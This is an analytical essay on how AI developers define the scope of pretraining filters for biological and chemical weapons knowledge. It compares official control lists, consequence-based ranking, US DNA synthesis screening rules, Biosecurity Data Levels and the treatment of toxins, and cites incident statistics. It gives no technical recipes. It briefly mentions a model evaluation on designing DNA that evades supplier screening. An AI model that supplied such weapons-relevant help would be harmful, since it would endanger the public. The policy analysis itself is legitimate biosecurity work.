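OpenAI's rules appear to be unchanged. When it published a separate framework for new legal requirements in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. For Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the Forum's table records the rules as of May 2025, which may have changed since.

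Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has replaced the CBRN category in its thresholds with chemical and biological weapons, which it divides into known and novel ones.

A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them. The threshold for novel weapons applies to much stronger groups, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches it if it could take the place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, and so allow such a team to complete the whole process from design to use.

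Anthropic explains in a footnote that its novel-weapons threshold refers to weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. This is closer to a pandemic standard than anything in the Forum's table, but it doesn't require an infection or deaths. A new crop disease that did as much damage as COVID-19 would qualify, though a threat on that scale is much easier to imagine as a human pandemic.

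Anthropic also changed how much help a model must give to reach this threshold. The earlier version applied to AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The current version requires that the model "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it revised the threshold in May to better fit the threat it was concerned about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in a later risk report that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but concludes that they do not meet the new standard. The revision made the threshold harder to reach but did not remove any category of weapon.

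### How the focus becomes narrower in practice

The threshold for known weapons covers both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic states in the February risk report, in a note on priorities within that category, that it prioritizes pandemic threats. Someone who read only the policy would expect toxins to receive the same attention as viruses.

The choice of automated tests narrows the focus further, to viruses. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran three automated evaluations of knowledge about known biological weapons. One used long planning tasks about viruses, another used virology questions with images, and the third tested whether the model could design DNA fragments for viruses that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. None concerned toxins, bacteria or fungi. The full assessment was wider, since human experts also tested the model on chemical weapons.

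Other companies rely on similar tests. Ho and Berg found that the three most common public tests in developers' biological risk assessments were a virology test, a set of general biology research tasks, and the pandemic-centred benchmark by Li and colleagues. They considered the virology test the most informative of the three about real danger, so developers have a good reason to use it. But a company whose best test covers virology will also know more about its models' virology abilities than about their other biological abilities, and can more easily show that a virology filter works.

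The assessment of Mythos 5.1 included a defensive exercise on crop disease. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Although the exercise was not designed to measure help to an attacker, it shows that a model's help with crop disease can largely make up for a lack of specialist training, and that this knowledge has protective uses that a filter might remove.

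Anthropic's restrictions on what users can ask, by contrast, extend well beyond pandemics. After the August 2026 update, Fable 5 still diverted professional questions on toxicology and molecular design as well as virology. Safeguards on the company's 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the wider restrictions on recent models to those models' ability to assist with complex research.

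The same publication includes five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic disrupted, three involving viruses and two involving toxins or venoms. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is, and it does not claim that the scientists involved meant harm. But even though Anthropic puts pandemics first, it found the work on toxins serious enough to investigate and to ban the users.

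### Does severity mean only human deaths?

The main objection to filtering only human pandemic threats is that this measures severity by human deaths alone. An outbreak among cattle or a failed harvest can ruin farmers, close export markets and raise food prices without infecting anyone. Under US law, such losses are a reason to control a pathogen, but a filter designed around human deaths would not take them into account.

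Anthropic's documents do not quite support the objection as stated. The February risk report counts economic damage alongside loss of life. It cites a 2020 United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly $8.5 trillion in output over two years, and an International Monetary Fund projection of $28 trillion by 2025. In its June proposals for government regulation, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage". That definition could include a disease that harms only farming.

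All the economic losses in the February report come from human pandemics. Anthropic uses them to show how bad a pandemic would be, but does not consider whether a crop or livestock disease could cause losses on that scale by itself. It compares pandemic threats with chemical weapons and explains its ranking, but makes no such comparison for agricultural diseases.

The reasons it gives for excluding chemical weapons would not be enough to exclude agricultural diseases either. A livestock disease can spread from farm to farm after a single release, so an attacker would not need to repeat the attack many times. The argument from spread therefore applies to some agricultural diseases as well as to human ones. To exclude them, a developer would also have to argue that they do much less harm, or that harm to people should count for much more.

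Anthropic's definitions differ on how large the harm must be. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, catastrophic risk refers to the most severe potential harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Very few farm diseases could meet that standard, and far more could cause the "significant damage" in the June proposals. The policy sets Anthropic's own priorities and the June proposals concern legal duties, but a developer deciding on a filter's scope would still have to choose between the two definitions.

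Defenders of a narrow filter can acknowledge economic harm and still argue that attention to lesser harms takes attention away from the worst ones. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its scaling policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. The company deals with other harms through its usage rules and separate research.

This reply depends on how much the threats differ in severity. If the worst plausible outcome of one threat is a thousand times as bad as that of another, the lesser threat has the same expected harm only if it is a thousand times as likely. Few people would claim that attacks on crops are that much more likely. If the difference in severity is only tenfold, a lesser threat that is easier to carry out could deserve as much attention. The gap in expected harm also shrinks if making a pandemic virus is as difficult as the virologists cited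 by Ho and Berg believe.

When a team decides where to spend its next month of work, how much that work would reduce the risk is also a better guide than total expected harm. A team that has already removed most of the dangerous virology from its data might reduce risk more by starting on toxins than by slightly improving its virology filter, but a team without a reliable virology filter should probably finish one first.

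How much adding a category takes away from the others depends on which resources the developer is short of. Computing power is unlikely to be the constraint, since filtering adds little to the computation needed for training. The people who build and test classifiers would have to divide their time among the categories. But specialists in plant disease would not otherwise be working on pandemic viruses, so asking them to define a category takes little expertise away from the worst threats.

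## Two ways to define a wider scope: control lists or consequences

A developer that thinks a filter limited to human pandemics is too narrow needs another rule for deciding what to remove. It could adopt the official control lists in full, or it could judge each piece of knowledge by the harm it might lead to, whatever organism or substance it concerns. The two rules differ most on toxins. The US and Australia Group lists include them, while two leading proposals for ranking biological risks from AI by their consequences give them low priority or leave them out.

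### The case for adopting the lists whole

The control lists are public, but O'Brien and colleagues found no leading developer that had disclosed precisely what its filter removed. If a company announced that its filter covered every entry on the Australia Group's lists, a researcher could question the model about each entry and report where the filter had failed. Two companies that used the same lists could also compare their results.

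The lists also have legal authority. For the US list, a statute sets the criteria officials consider, and the public can comment before the list changes. A company that withholds knowledge from a model with millions of users is making a decision about science on other people's behalf. It can defend that decision more easily if an accountable body has already judged the subject dangerous than if its own staff drew up the list in private.

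Specialists keep the lists up to date. The two US departments must review theirs regularly, and the Department of Agriculture has its own veterinarians and plant pathologists, whereas an AI developer would have to hire such experts. Because the lists already cover toxins, crop and livestock diseases and many zoonotic agents, a developer who adopts them does not have to decide how to weigh crop losses against human deaths.

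A list of names is about as clear as a rule can be, whereas rules that depend on judgement have a poor record in this field. Under US policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, scientists have had to judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will make an organism more infectious. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that such standards are vague and often applied by non-experts. They want rules that leave little room for local decisions, so that similar cases are treated alike. The US government seems to agree, since ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the research policy of July 2026 as one clear standard replacing several "complex and subjective" ones.

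Publishing the exact scope of a filter would show a potential attacker which subjects a model can still answer questions about. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has a similar concern about DNA orders. It wants policies on these orders to preserve what Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a potential attacker should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. For filters, the drawback of publishing is probably small, because anyone can find out what a model can answer by asking it.

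### The case against lists for judging AI

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, make the fullest argument against using lists in this way in their 2024 preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They focus on evaluations, which test what a model can do, and especially on models trained on biological data. Much of their argument also applies to filters, because tests and filters both need a definition of dangerous knowledge.

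When Pannu and colleagues surveyed 12 AI developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed account of how they tested for biological risk. The developers had no shared view of which dangers to test for. Pannu and colleagues advised against using control lists to define those dangers, although the lists were an obvious option.

Part of their objection is that lists are rigid. They quote an earlier review that found pathogen lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. A list can be too specific if it names one species but omits an equally dangerous relative, and too ambiguous if one name covers both harmless and deadly strains, as with avian influenza.

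Lists also miss new threats. Biotechnologists increasingly take parts from one organism to give new traits to another, so a dangerous trait can turn up in something that isn't on any list. In 2006 a panel of the US National Academies, chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, concluded that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. It advised governments to look at the properties that make pathogens and toxins dangerous and at how new technology could alter them.

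The last objection is that lists give false assurance. Someone who has checked every entry may think the work is done and stop watching for dangers not yet listed.

Pannu and colleagues accept that lists set clear boundaries that make policies easy to follow, and they still recommend them for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. Their case for focusing on capabilities instead rests on two decades of expert reports. These are some evidence, but none of them compared a list-based test with a capability-based test on the same AI model to see which missed more.

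The objections also apply differently to filters and tests. A test has to anticipate what a future model might help someone create, which may have no name yet. A filter works on existing documents, and most writing about dangerous pathogens names them, so a list that omits organisms that have not been engineered yet weakens a filter less than a test. The more serious gap for a filter is writing about methods, because a paper on a general laboratory technique may not mention any listed organism, and a filter that looks for listed names would keep it.

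False assurance is a bigger problem for a filter than for tests, because a team can add a missing subject to its tests within weeks but cannot easily add one to a filter after training.

### Ranking knowledge by the worst it could lead to

Instead of lists, Pannu and colleagues start from seven kinds of capability taken from earlier US policy on dual-use research. Each describes something a person might do to an agent or toxin, such as making it more harmful or more resistant to treatment, without naming a species. They then prioritize by how bad the result could be, saying developers should look first at capabilities that could lead to a human pandemic "or similar pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment". Intent doesn't matter under this approach, so a model that made a catastrophic laboratory accident more likely would count as much as one that helped a terrorist.

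A filter based on this approach would flag a document if it would help someone do one of the seven things and the result could keep spreading by itself on a large scale. The leaflet on bottling vegetables, the farm bulletin on wheat fungus and the count of infected ducks don't meet the first criterion. A specialist paper on making a toxin more potent would meet only the first, while a paper on making a livestock virus spread more easily would meet both.

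This sorting is much better than a keyword filter's because it keeps the harmless documents in all three categories. It is also harder to carry out, because someone has to label enough real documents to train a classifier, and people will disagree about the borderline ones. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a written definition of harm may not be enough by itself.

Defining scope by consequences covers some agricultural threats that a filter for human pandemics would miss. Pannu and colleagues name panzootics (pandemics among animals) and plant pandemics alongside human ones, but they do not specify how many countries, farms or species an outbreak must reach. A cattle virus that crosses continents would surely qualify, but a crop disease confined to one region might not, even if it is on a control list and would ruin the growers there.

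Their published advice also leaves some doubt about how seriously to take the agricultural part. The 2025 version recommends starting with what US research policy at the time called Category 2, which covered experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential "such that it may pose a significant threat to public health". Public health normally means human health, so a developer who used that wording could reasonably skip a virus that only kills pigs, even though Pannu and colleagues say that Category 2 matters because such work could cause pandemics in people, animals or plants.

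Toxins have lower priority. The 2024 version referred to "new biological constructs" that could lead to pandemics, and the 2025 version changed this to "transmissible biological constructs". It also added that toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can harm even large groups of people but "are self-limited". All seven kinds of capability still apply to toxins as well as to pathogens, and Pannu and colleagues say that every one deserves assessment. But a developer with limited time may never reach the bottom of the list, in which case ranking toxins last has nearly the same effect as leaving them out.

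### Is it feasible to cover everything?

In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues justified this order partly on the grounds that testing a model for its ability to contribute to any possible biological accident or misdeed, however minor, would be "an infeasibly large challenge". They added that the gains in safety would not justify the loss of scientific knowledge and preparedness for epidemics. In the published version, they changed the quoted phrase to "a significant challenge" and removed the sentence about those losses.

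The milder claim, that wide coverage is merely difficult, is easier to believe. It gives a developer a reason to begin with pandemics, but it doesn't justify stopping there once the developer has more staff or better tools.

Either version is an argument against an unlimited scope, which hardly anyone proposes. A filter covering every entry on the US and Australia Group lists would be far wider than one for human pandemics, but still finite. Preparing that many definitions and examples would be a large project for a company, but governments have already done part of the work.

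The dropped sentence about cost may matter more for filters than for tests, because a test that covers too much wastes the time of the people who run it, while an overly broad filter takes useful knowledge away from everyone who uses the model. Pannu and colleagues say that security measures should work like "a scalpel rather than an ax". A filter that removes every document mentioning a listed name is less precise than they recommend.

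### Sequences of concern: from listed agents to harmful functions

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same choice for much longer than AI developers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and that within a few years private groups had written software that companies could use voluntarily to check orders. The software compares each order with a database of known sequences. If it finds a sequence of concern, the company checks who the customer is and why they want it.

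The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) from HHS, the US health department, revises guidance first published in 2010 and defines a sequence of concern in two steps. First, a sequence counts if its closest match belongs to an agent or toxin on the select agent list or the US export control list, unless the same sequence also occurs in something unregulated. Second, as soon as it is practical, providers should also flag any sequence known to contribute to pathogenicity (the ability to cause disease) or toxicity, even if it comes from an unregulated organism.

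HHS gave much the same reason as Pannu and colleagues, writing that the regulated pathogens and toxins "do not represent the entirety of the potential risks" from misuse of synthetic genetic material. But it chose a very different scope. In a footnote, HHS explains that the harm may threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, animal or plant products, or the environment. It treats toxins the same way as pathogens. The guidance sets no minimum severity, so a sequence that worsens a minor disease of garden plants could qualify.

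"Judging by consequences" can therefore mean two things. HHS asked whether a sequence contributes to harm at all, which gives a wider scope than the lists, while Pannu and colleagues asked how large the harm could become, which gives a narrower scope for toxins. A developer that says its filter targets dangerous knowledge rather than named organisms still has to specify which test it uses.

Such a broad definition was workable for HHS because a customer whose order is flagged can still receive the DNA after showing a research plan, a university affiliation or a record of publications. One stated goal of the guidance is to minimise disruption to legitimate research. A pretraining filter cannot make exceptions for legitimate users. Once it removes a document, the model cannot provide that knowledge to plant breeders or poisoners, so an equally broad definition hinders legitimate users much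 more.

Sequence screening can also use evidence that text filtering lacks. Under the 2023 guidance, a sequence counts as contributing to harm if published experiments have verified a direct and harmful effect on a host. Where no experiments exist, close similarity to a sequence with a verified effect is enough. A screening company can look this up, but no database links passages of text to the harm people have done with them.

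Some of the exceptions would also work well for text filters. A sequence does not count if it also occurs in an unregulated organism, so companies do not flag genes that dangerous and harmless bacteria share. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), later gained a similar exception for sequences that meet the definition but pose no known risk, so companies need not check the customers who order them. A text filter could likewise keep any passage that would be equally true of an organism outside its scope, such as general advice on disinfecting a barn.

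### The status of DNA screening in late 2026

The 2023 guidance was advisory, but OSTP's April 2024 framework required screening for federally funded research and set a date for the wider definition. Rutgers University told its researchers that, from 13 October 2026, sequences of concern would include those known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, even when they do not come from regulated agents.

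On 5 November 2026, less than a month after that date, the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, summarises the main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* People and institutions with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA; the threshold in the 2023 guidance was 200. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

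The most important change for scope is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Under the 2023 guidance, each organisation was supposed to define and document its own criteria. NTI describes sequences of concern under the new policy as DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, so toxins remain in scope. NIST's technical choices will largely determine how far the category extends beyond regulated agents.

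Those choices have not yet been made. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding will arrive. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague.

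The policy also applies only to those who take federal research money. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. One, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells to US customers to screen, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US conditions for market access could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty.

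If that happens, NIST's list could become a third official reference for AI developers, alongside the select agent and Australia Group lists. It would suit filtering better than those lists because it would cover information that can be turned into a hazard, while they mainly cover physical samples and shipments. But it would consist of genetic sequences, so developers would still have to work out which prose corresponds to them.

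### Biosecurity Data Levels, tier by tier

Bloomfield and colleagues, including several researchers who worked with Pannu on the critique of lists, have proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) that rank biological data directly by the dangerous capabilities an AI model might gain from training on it. Despite the similar name, BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, and data at one BDL need not come from a laboratory at the same biosafety level.

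BDL-0 contains all biological data not listed in the other levels. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be the vast majority of biological data and would place no restrictions on it.

BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The main examples are genome sequences and protein structures. It includes data on crop viruses as well as human ones. Researchers could still get the data through managed access that records who used it.

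BDL-2 concerns virus families that could cause pandemics in animals other than humans. It covers data on properties such as which species a virus can infect, how well it survives in the environment and whether it can cross into people. Researchers would have to prove their identity before using the data. Many of the livestock viruses on the control lists would probably belong in BDL-2, along with some zoonotic ones.

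BDL-3 covers virus families likely to infect people, and data on how easily they spread, how severe the illness is and how well immunity and medicines work against them. It also covers some viruses found in animals that are known candidates for infecting humans, including fruit bats and primates. An overseer would have to approve each use. Much of the work would take place inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where scientists bring their code and only checked results can leave.

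BDL-4 covers data on variants that belong to families likely to cause human pandemics and are more dangerous than anything known in nature. It has the strictest controls, including screening before access.

Every level above BDL-0 covers only viruses, so data on toxins, bacteria and fungi falls into BDL-0 and has no restrictions, however dangerous the agent. This includes data on fungi that destroy crops and on the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, which the United States regulates as select agents.

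BDL-2 refers only to pandemics in animals, so it leaves out plant diseases, even those caused by viruses. Yet when Bloomfield and colleagues explain what they want to prevent, they quote the earlier definition of severe harm, which includes pandemic-like events "in animals, plants or the environment". No level specifically covers detailed data on how a crop virus spreads, so such data would be at BDL-1 at most.

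The gap probably reflects the available evidence more than any judgement that toxins or crop fungi are safe. The group's main evidence comes from viruses. Leaving viral data out of training weakened ESM3 on virus-related tests and left Evo 2 poor at predictions about human viruses. When some of the group trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, its predictions for other human viruses improved. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and describe the scheme as hypotheses to test. A developer who cited BDL-0 as an expert finding that toxin data is harmless would be misreading the scheme.

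The ranking also assumes that models are unlikely to work out what a virus does from genomes alone, because biology is so complex. The higher levels therefore mostly contain functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does. The authors acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can do this more generally, the lower levels will be more dangerous than the scheme suggests, and the authors say the scheme would need revision.

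### New datasets and old web pages

The BDL scheme is meant for new datasets, before they become generally available to AI developers. Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly exclude existing data. They want scientists to classify a project's data before collecting it, under rules from an independent Pathogen Data Board. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would apply to both privately funded and government-funded scientists.

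The scheme therefore does not govern a language model's web training text, which is already public and often about organisms that have been in textbooks for a century. None of its levels specifies how to handle a veterinary manual or a newspaper article on bird flu.

Controlling data at the source can keep people from retraining an open model on it, which a filter cannot do. In the 2024 preprint, Pannu and colleagues describe how the developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses of eukaryotes out of its training data. Because anyone could retrain the model, other scientists had trained it on such viruses within a few weeks. Pannu and colleagues conclude that the exclusion did little to reduce real-world risk. An open model is safer to release if the data needed for retraining is controlled. Nobody can control text that is already on millions of web pages in this way, but the filtered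 language models in the *Deep Ignorance* study did resist a good deal of retraining.

Two features of the scheme would still help someone designing a text filter. The first is that it is graded. A filter must either keep or remove each document, but the developer can set a different threshold for each subject. The filter could remove papers on human pandemic viruses even when the classifier gives a low probability that they are dangerous, and papers on cattle viruses only when that probability is very high. This would give agricultural diseases some coverage while harming vets and farmers less than a single strict threshold would.

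The other is a rule for emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives. A data archive can lift restrictions overnight, but a developer who had filtered out the literature on a livestock disease could not restore it in time for an outbreak, except by giving the model documents to read as it works. This is a reason to be more cautious about filtering out data on diseases that regularly break out on farms.

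### How each approach sorts the three categories

In practice, definitions based on lists and those based on consequences overlap. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise rules that depend on what is "reasonably anticipated", yet each of their own four restricted levels begins with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. Because they know this wording is too loose for daily use, they want the Board to specify the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong at each level, which would produce a list. DNA screening has also moved from a broad definition of harmful function to a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains.

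A company that sets its filter's scope by consequences will probably still need a list, since the people who label training examples need to know what to look for. Unlike the official lists, this one would have entries chosen for what can be learned from text, and the company could publish its reasons for each. The control lists would make a good starting point, because the company would then have to explain why it left out a toxin or crop disease that governments regulate. The table shows how often it would have to explain an omission under each scheme.

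| Approach | Toxins | Crop and livestock diseases | Zoonotic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control lists | Covered if listed | Covered if listed | Covered if listed, but not as a separate category |
| Pannu and colleagues | Low priority, because the harm is self-limited | Covered if they could cause a pandemic among animals or plants | Covered if they could cause a pandemic in people or animals |
| HHS guidance of 2023 | Covered if regulated or if the sequence contributes to toxicity | Covered if regulated or if the sequence contributes to disease | Covered on the same terms |
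| Biosecurity Data Levels | BDL-0, no restrictions | Crop viruses at most BDL-1; livestock viruses BDL-1 or BDL-2; bacteria and fungi BDL-0 | Viruses BDL-1 to BDL-4, depending on the family and the type of data; bacteria and fungi BDL-0 |

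## Toxins: does harm that cannot spread belong in the filter?

A toxin harms only the people who receive a dose, so supporters of a narrow filter leave toxins out. Those who would include them reply that a limited attack may be far more likely than a pandemic, because the attacker often doesn't need to obtain a living pathogen or keep it alive. Some evidence supports each claim. There is much less evidence on whether a filter would help, which depends on how many would-be poisoners fail because they lack knowledge that a language model could supply.

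### What AI tools could design in 2025

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) compares toxins directly with agents that spread. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, produced the study with sponsorship from the Department of Defense. It examines three tasks: designing single biological molecules such as toxins, altering an existing pathogen to make it more harmful, and designing a new virus.

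Specialised AI tools could already do the first task, designing toxins and redesigning known ones with different amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They gave limited help with the second. No tool could do the third, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do it.

The gap exists because a designer has to get more right for a virus than for a toxin. A toxin is a single molecule, but a virus has to infect cells, copy itself and pass to the next host, which depends on many parts of the virus and on the host's biology. Even with a toxin, someone still has to make and test the molecule, and the committee found that AI design tools did not remove that work.

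AI had therefore advanced furthest on toxins, the threat expected to cause the least widespread harm. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the news release on the study, gives the committee's view that harm from designed toxins would probably be local rather than epidemic in scale.

That finding is weaker support for leaving toxins out than it seems. The committee's task was to study transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics, and it included toxins as the simplest design problem leading up to those threats. Any toxin attack looks local compared with a pandemic. The committee did not estimate how likely such an attack is, and it explained that a formal risk assessment would also have to consider intent.

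The study also excluded general chatbots. A protein-design tool helps a trained user invent a molecule, while a chatbot can explain existing knowledge to a beginner. Someone who wants to poison people does not need a new toxin. The study is therefore good evidence about design tools, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a language model should learn toxicology.

Design tools have improved since March 2025. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) describes new open versions of the ESM protein models from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation. In work aimed at drug discovery, one of them designed proteins that bind tightly to five targets in cancer and immunology, and laboratory tests confirmed the results. People still had to make and test the proteins, so the barrier that the committee stressed remains.

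The safeguards on such models mostly concern viruses. Besides viral data, the developers of the open version of ESM3 removed some proteins from organisms on the US select agent list, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. A rule based on listed organisms can miss a toxin from an unlisted plant or animal. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded viral proteins from training, performance hardly changed on other proteins, which include the protein toxins made by bacteria, plants and animals.

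### Attacks and plots since 1990

The best public counts come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's database of ideologically motivated events involving CBRN weapons, including plots that never became attacks, and a newer, smaller database of purely criminal events.

| | Ideological events, 1990–2024 | Criminal events, mostly 2014–2023 |
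|---|---|---|
| All events, including plots | 593 | 71 |
| Events involving a biological agent | 22.3% | 40.8% |
| Share of those biological events involving a toxin | 51% | 100% |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 48 |
| Attacks and attempts with a chemical agent | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| Attacks and attempts with a biological agent | 28 | 9 |
| Known deaths, all weapon types | 546 | 64 |
| Known injuries, all weapon types | At least 5,845 | At least 3,180 |

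Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 in the ideological database used only toxins. Judging by these records alone, a person outside government is more likely to try a toxin than any other biological weapon.

Ideological events involving toxins are still rare. The percentages work out to about 67 in 35 years, or roughly two a year, and most never became attacks. Ideological attackers also used chemical agents more than eight times as often as biological ones. If likelihood is the reason to filter toxins, it is a stronger reason to filter industrial chemicals, and a developer who applied it consistently would soon remove a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

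The casualty figures combine all types of weapon, so they don't give a separate toll for toxins. They are also incomplete, because public information was too thin to establish how many people died in 28 of the ideological attacks, and the number of injured is unknown in 38.

START's researchers used only public sources, with no government files or interviews, so countries with open courts and a free press show up more often. The United States accounts for 62% of the criminal events. Binder thinks this is probably because its court records are easier to get. Because cases are sorted by motive, the ideological database also leaves out four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, which were plainly criminal.

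Binder also finds that the people in these records generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access. Ignorance may be holding many attackers back, in which case a helpful model would be dangerous. But twelve lone criminals each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, and only one of them is known to have had an advanced education. Most of the events predate capable language models, so the records cannot show how much difference a model would make.

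### Two treaties and two tests

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both ban toxin weapons. Crowley and Dando (2023) argue in *Lost in the Gap* that this double coverage conceals a gap. They quote an earlier warning from Julian Perry Robinson, a specialist on both treaties, that officials responsible for one treaty had used the overlap to leave toxins to the other. He feared the overlap would become "a gulf into which things disappear".

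US agencies also class toxins as both biological and chemical threats. The CDC, which helps run the select agent programme, counts ten biotoxins among its chemical threat agents, according to DomPrep, a trade publication on emergency preparedness.

On paper, AI companies' policies avoid this problem by grouping biological and chemical threats together, so a toxin is covered whether it is classified as biological or chemical. O'Brien and colleagues quote OpenAI's reference to a single "Biological and Chemical domain", and Anthropic's current thresholds also combine the two.

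Developers also separate biology from chemistry when they test their models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an AI coding model, gives one score for 1,273 biology questions and another for 408 chemistry questions, both taken from the benchmark by Li and colleagues. It says the biology questions cover biological systems, pathogens and biotechnology, and the chemistry questions cover synthesis and dual-use chemical agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the topics of the same chemistry test mostly by activity, such as synthesis, purification and analysis. Questions about toxins could appear in either set, but neither report scores them separately. If a developer filtered its data and both scores fell, it still would not know whether the model had lost any knowledge of toxins.

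Filters can miss toxins in the same way. A specialist paper on purifying a venom component for use as a painkiller would contain few of the terms on a keyword list drawn from papers about pandemic viruses, so it might pass a biology filter without further review. It might also pass a chemistry filter trained on texts about nerve agents and industrial gases, because it would be full of species names, cells and proteins. If different teams built the two filters, each could reasonably assume that the other had dealt with venom. Treating toxins as a separate category, with its own labelled examples and test questions, would solve this.

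The treaties don't define this category in a way that a filter could use. *Chemical Warfare Agents* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. PreventionWeb's hazard profile *Biological Agents* says that no purely scientific definition of the prohibited items is possible, because biological material can serve peaceful or hostile ends. A classifier has only a document's text, so it can't check the purpose and size of a toxin stock as an inspector can.

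A definition of "toxin" that doesn't specify purpose or quantity is very broad. For Crowley and Dando, a toxin is any poisonous material of natural origin, or a synthetic version of it, that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate. They list capsaicinoids, the compounds that make chillies hot, among the natural substances that police use for riot control. A developer who used that definition in a classifier would have to decide how to treat recipes that contain chillies.

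### Medicines, food and poison treatment

Doctors use some toxins as medicines, so documents about their potency and effects are often medical. *Dilemmas of a Dual-Use Technology*, an article on toxins in medicine and warfare, reported that worldwide use in therapy and research had grown from a few grams a year to hundreds of grams. It projected that future treatments would need tens to hundreds of kilograms a year. At that scale, it would be hard to tell a medical stockpile from a military one.

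A case in Syria shows how hard it can be to establish what a toxin was made for. In 2014 Syria declared a facility that had made ricin, a plant toxin, and said the production had been for medical purposes such as cancer research and treatment. But it declared the site as a chemical weapons production facility, and Crowley and Dando point out that this label excludes a small plant making such chemicals for permitted purposes. Syria also said it had disposed of all the ricin before joining the treaty, so inspectors never verified the amount. They confirmed that the facility was destroyed but, even with their legal powers, could not establish what it had been for. A text classifier is therefore unlikely to establish the purpose of a paper on ricin.

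Food safety advice poses a similar problem. Advice on bottling vegetables, storing grain or eating shellfish has to explain when a toxin is likely to be present so that readers can avoid those conditions. A filter that learned to associate such explanations with danger would remove the advice too.

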